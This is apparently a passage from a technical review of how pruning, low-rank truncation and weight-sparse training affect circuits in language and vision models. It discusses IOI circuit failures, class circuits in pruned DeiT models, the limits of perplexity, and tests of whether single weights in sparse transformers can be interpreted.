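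| 30% of neurons, smallest | 74.6 | 17.7 | −2.48 | 0.2 |
| 30% of neurons, random | 102.1 | 35.6 | −0.90 | 33.8 |
| 70% of neurons, smallest | 18,934 | 42.2 | −0.69 | 0.0 |

Removing the smallest 30% of neurons left all 26 heads of the IOI circuit in place, but the circuit favoured the wrong name. Mover head 9.9 put 60% of its attention on the repeated name and 12% on the correct one. The mover heads' direct contribution to the correct name's lead fell from +3.58 to −1.10. They still copied a name, but information from earlier layers directed them to the wrong one. Checking only that the circuit's heads are still present would not detect this failure.

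Perplexity is also a poor way to rank how much pruning damages IOI performance. The model without its smallest 30% of neurons has lower perplexity than the one without a random 30% of heads, but it is much worse at IOI. Removing 70% of the neurons destroys the model's ability to predict text, yet brings its IOI accuracy back towards the 50% expected from guessing between the two names.

However, pruning raised perplexity to 74.6, more than six times the original, and accuracy was only 17.7%, so the study doesn't show that pruning can damage a circuit while leaving the usual measures intact. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation is also doubtful. They attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, but their procedure removed those with the smallest input weights. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its average output, which could account for some of the damage if later layers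 rely on it.

Zhang's study of image classifiers has better controls, because it compares pruned models with one that had the same fine-tuning but no pruning. The pruned models are versions of DeiT-III, a vision transformer, that were retrained after losing 70 or 90% of their weights. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang trained a mask to find a small set of nodes (individual activations, or the query, key or value of an attention head) that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when all other nodes are set to their average values.

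At equal fidelity, a class circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.6 to 15.9% in the models pruned with Wanda. Circuits in the pruned models contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because those models had fewer weights overall. So pruning didn't make the decisions simpler, even though it made the weight graph split more cleanly into groups.

The circuits did show where the damage occurs. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without retraining, which cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the pruned weights inside the original alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights in other circuits or random nodes undid at most 42%.

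Pruned models may also have less redundancy. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the nodes with their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy. The retrained models with 70% of their weights removed kept only 50 to 55%, although their normal accuracy was within a few points of the original's. The study doesn't establish whether the pruned models use the same circuits as the original, because it compares the circuits' size and overlap, not what they compute.

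Neither study truncates singular values, and there is little circuit-level evidence on truncation. In the closest test, Merullo and colleagues kept only the component with the largest singular value in GPT-2 small's inhibition heads, which almost eliminated the inhibition effect. Keeping one component of 64 is a much harsher cut than most compression methods make, and those methods also use activations to choose directions. But the test shows that truncating by singular value can remove the part of a head that performs a known function.

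### Why perplexity and task masks don't settle the question

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a failure that affects few of them barely changes it. If a mechanism matters for one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by 0.005 and a perplexity of 8.00 becomes 8.04. Most of the compressed models described earlier differ from the originals by far more than that, so their perplexity can't rule out the loss of whole mechanisms. Even identical predictions wouldn't prove that the mechanism is the same, because models often have backup heads that can take over when others fail.

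The learned masks described earlier have the opposite problem, since they are trained to preserve only one task. Masking 91% of GPT-2 small's components on IOI doesn't produce a language model a tenth of the size, because the masked OV and MLP components still write to the residual stream and their weights must be kept. A general model also has to keep the components that other tasks use.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tries to shrink a circuit while preserving both the target behaviour and the rest of the model. It repeatedly cuts the circuit's least important connections and trains a small low-rank addition to the weights to reproduce the original outputs. It accepts a cut only if the model still performs the target behaviour and predicts other text adequately on new data. Otherwise, it restores the previous state. This test is stricter than checking one task, but the training may change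 how the model performs the behaviour, so the smaller circuit doesn't necessarily describe the original model.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Pruning removes weights from a computation that a model has already learned. Sparse training instead forces most weights to be zero throughout training, so the model has to learn a computation that needs few connections. Leo Gao and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, found that small language models trained this way needed circuits with about 16 times fewer connections than the circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity in a way that later pruning can't, but hasn't tested this by training a sparse version of the same vision transformer.

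Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test whether single weights in such models are interpretable. They set one MLP weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 descriptions of what those tokens have in common, each written as a short program. For one weight, the affected tokens clustered around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

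To score a description $f$, they measure how much of the increase in loss disappears when they restore the weight only where $f$ holds. Call this share $R_f$, and let $R_{\neg f}$ be the share that disappears when they restore it everywhere else. The score is

$$\min\,(R_f,\; 1 - R_{\neg f}).$$

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring the weight where the description holds reduces the increase to 0.002, so $R_f = 0.8$. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, so $R_{\neg f} = 0.1$. The score is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test also requires a reliably high average score on ten new samples of text.

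| Model | Training data | Pass on the original text (%) | Pass reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Jacob Drori | Simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Jacob Drori | Simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | General text | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights, which make up 1 to 2% of the weights in the sparse models. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. By the strict test, the sparse model's weights are about six times as likely to be readable as the other model's. The abstract's range for sparse models, 12 to 31%, is higher than the strict results.

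Part of the gap probably arises because a sparse model has fewer weights, so each has a larger effect that is easier to describe. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strict test, and the dense models had hardly any weights with such large effects. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

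The test identifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation. At least 85% of the non-zero weights in both sparse models fail its strict version. Readable circuits can also be misleading. Zhang cites Drori's warning that circuits found with learned masks may follow rules the full model doesn't use, even in models trained to have sparse weights.
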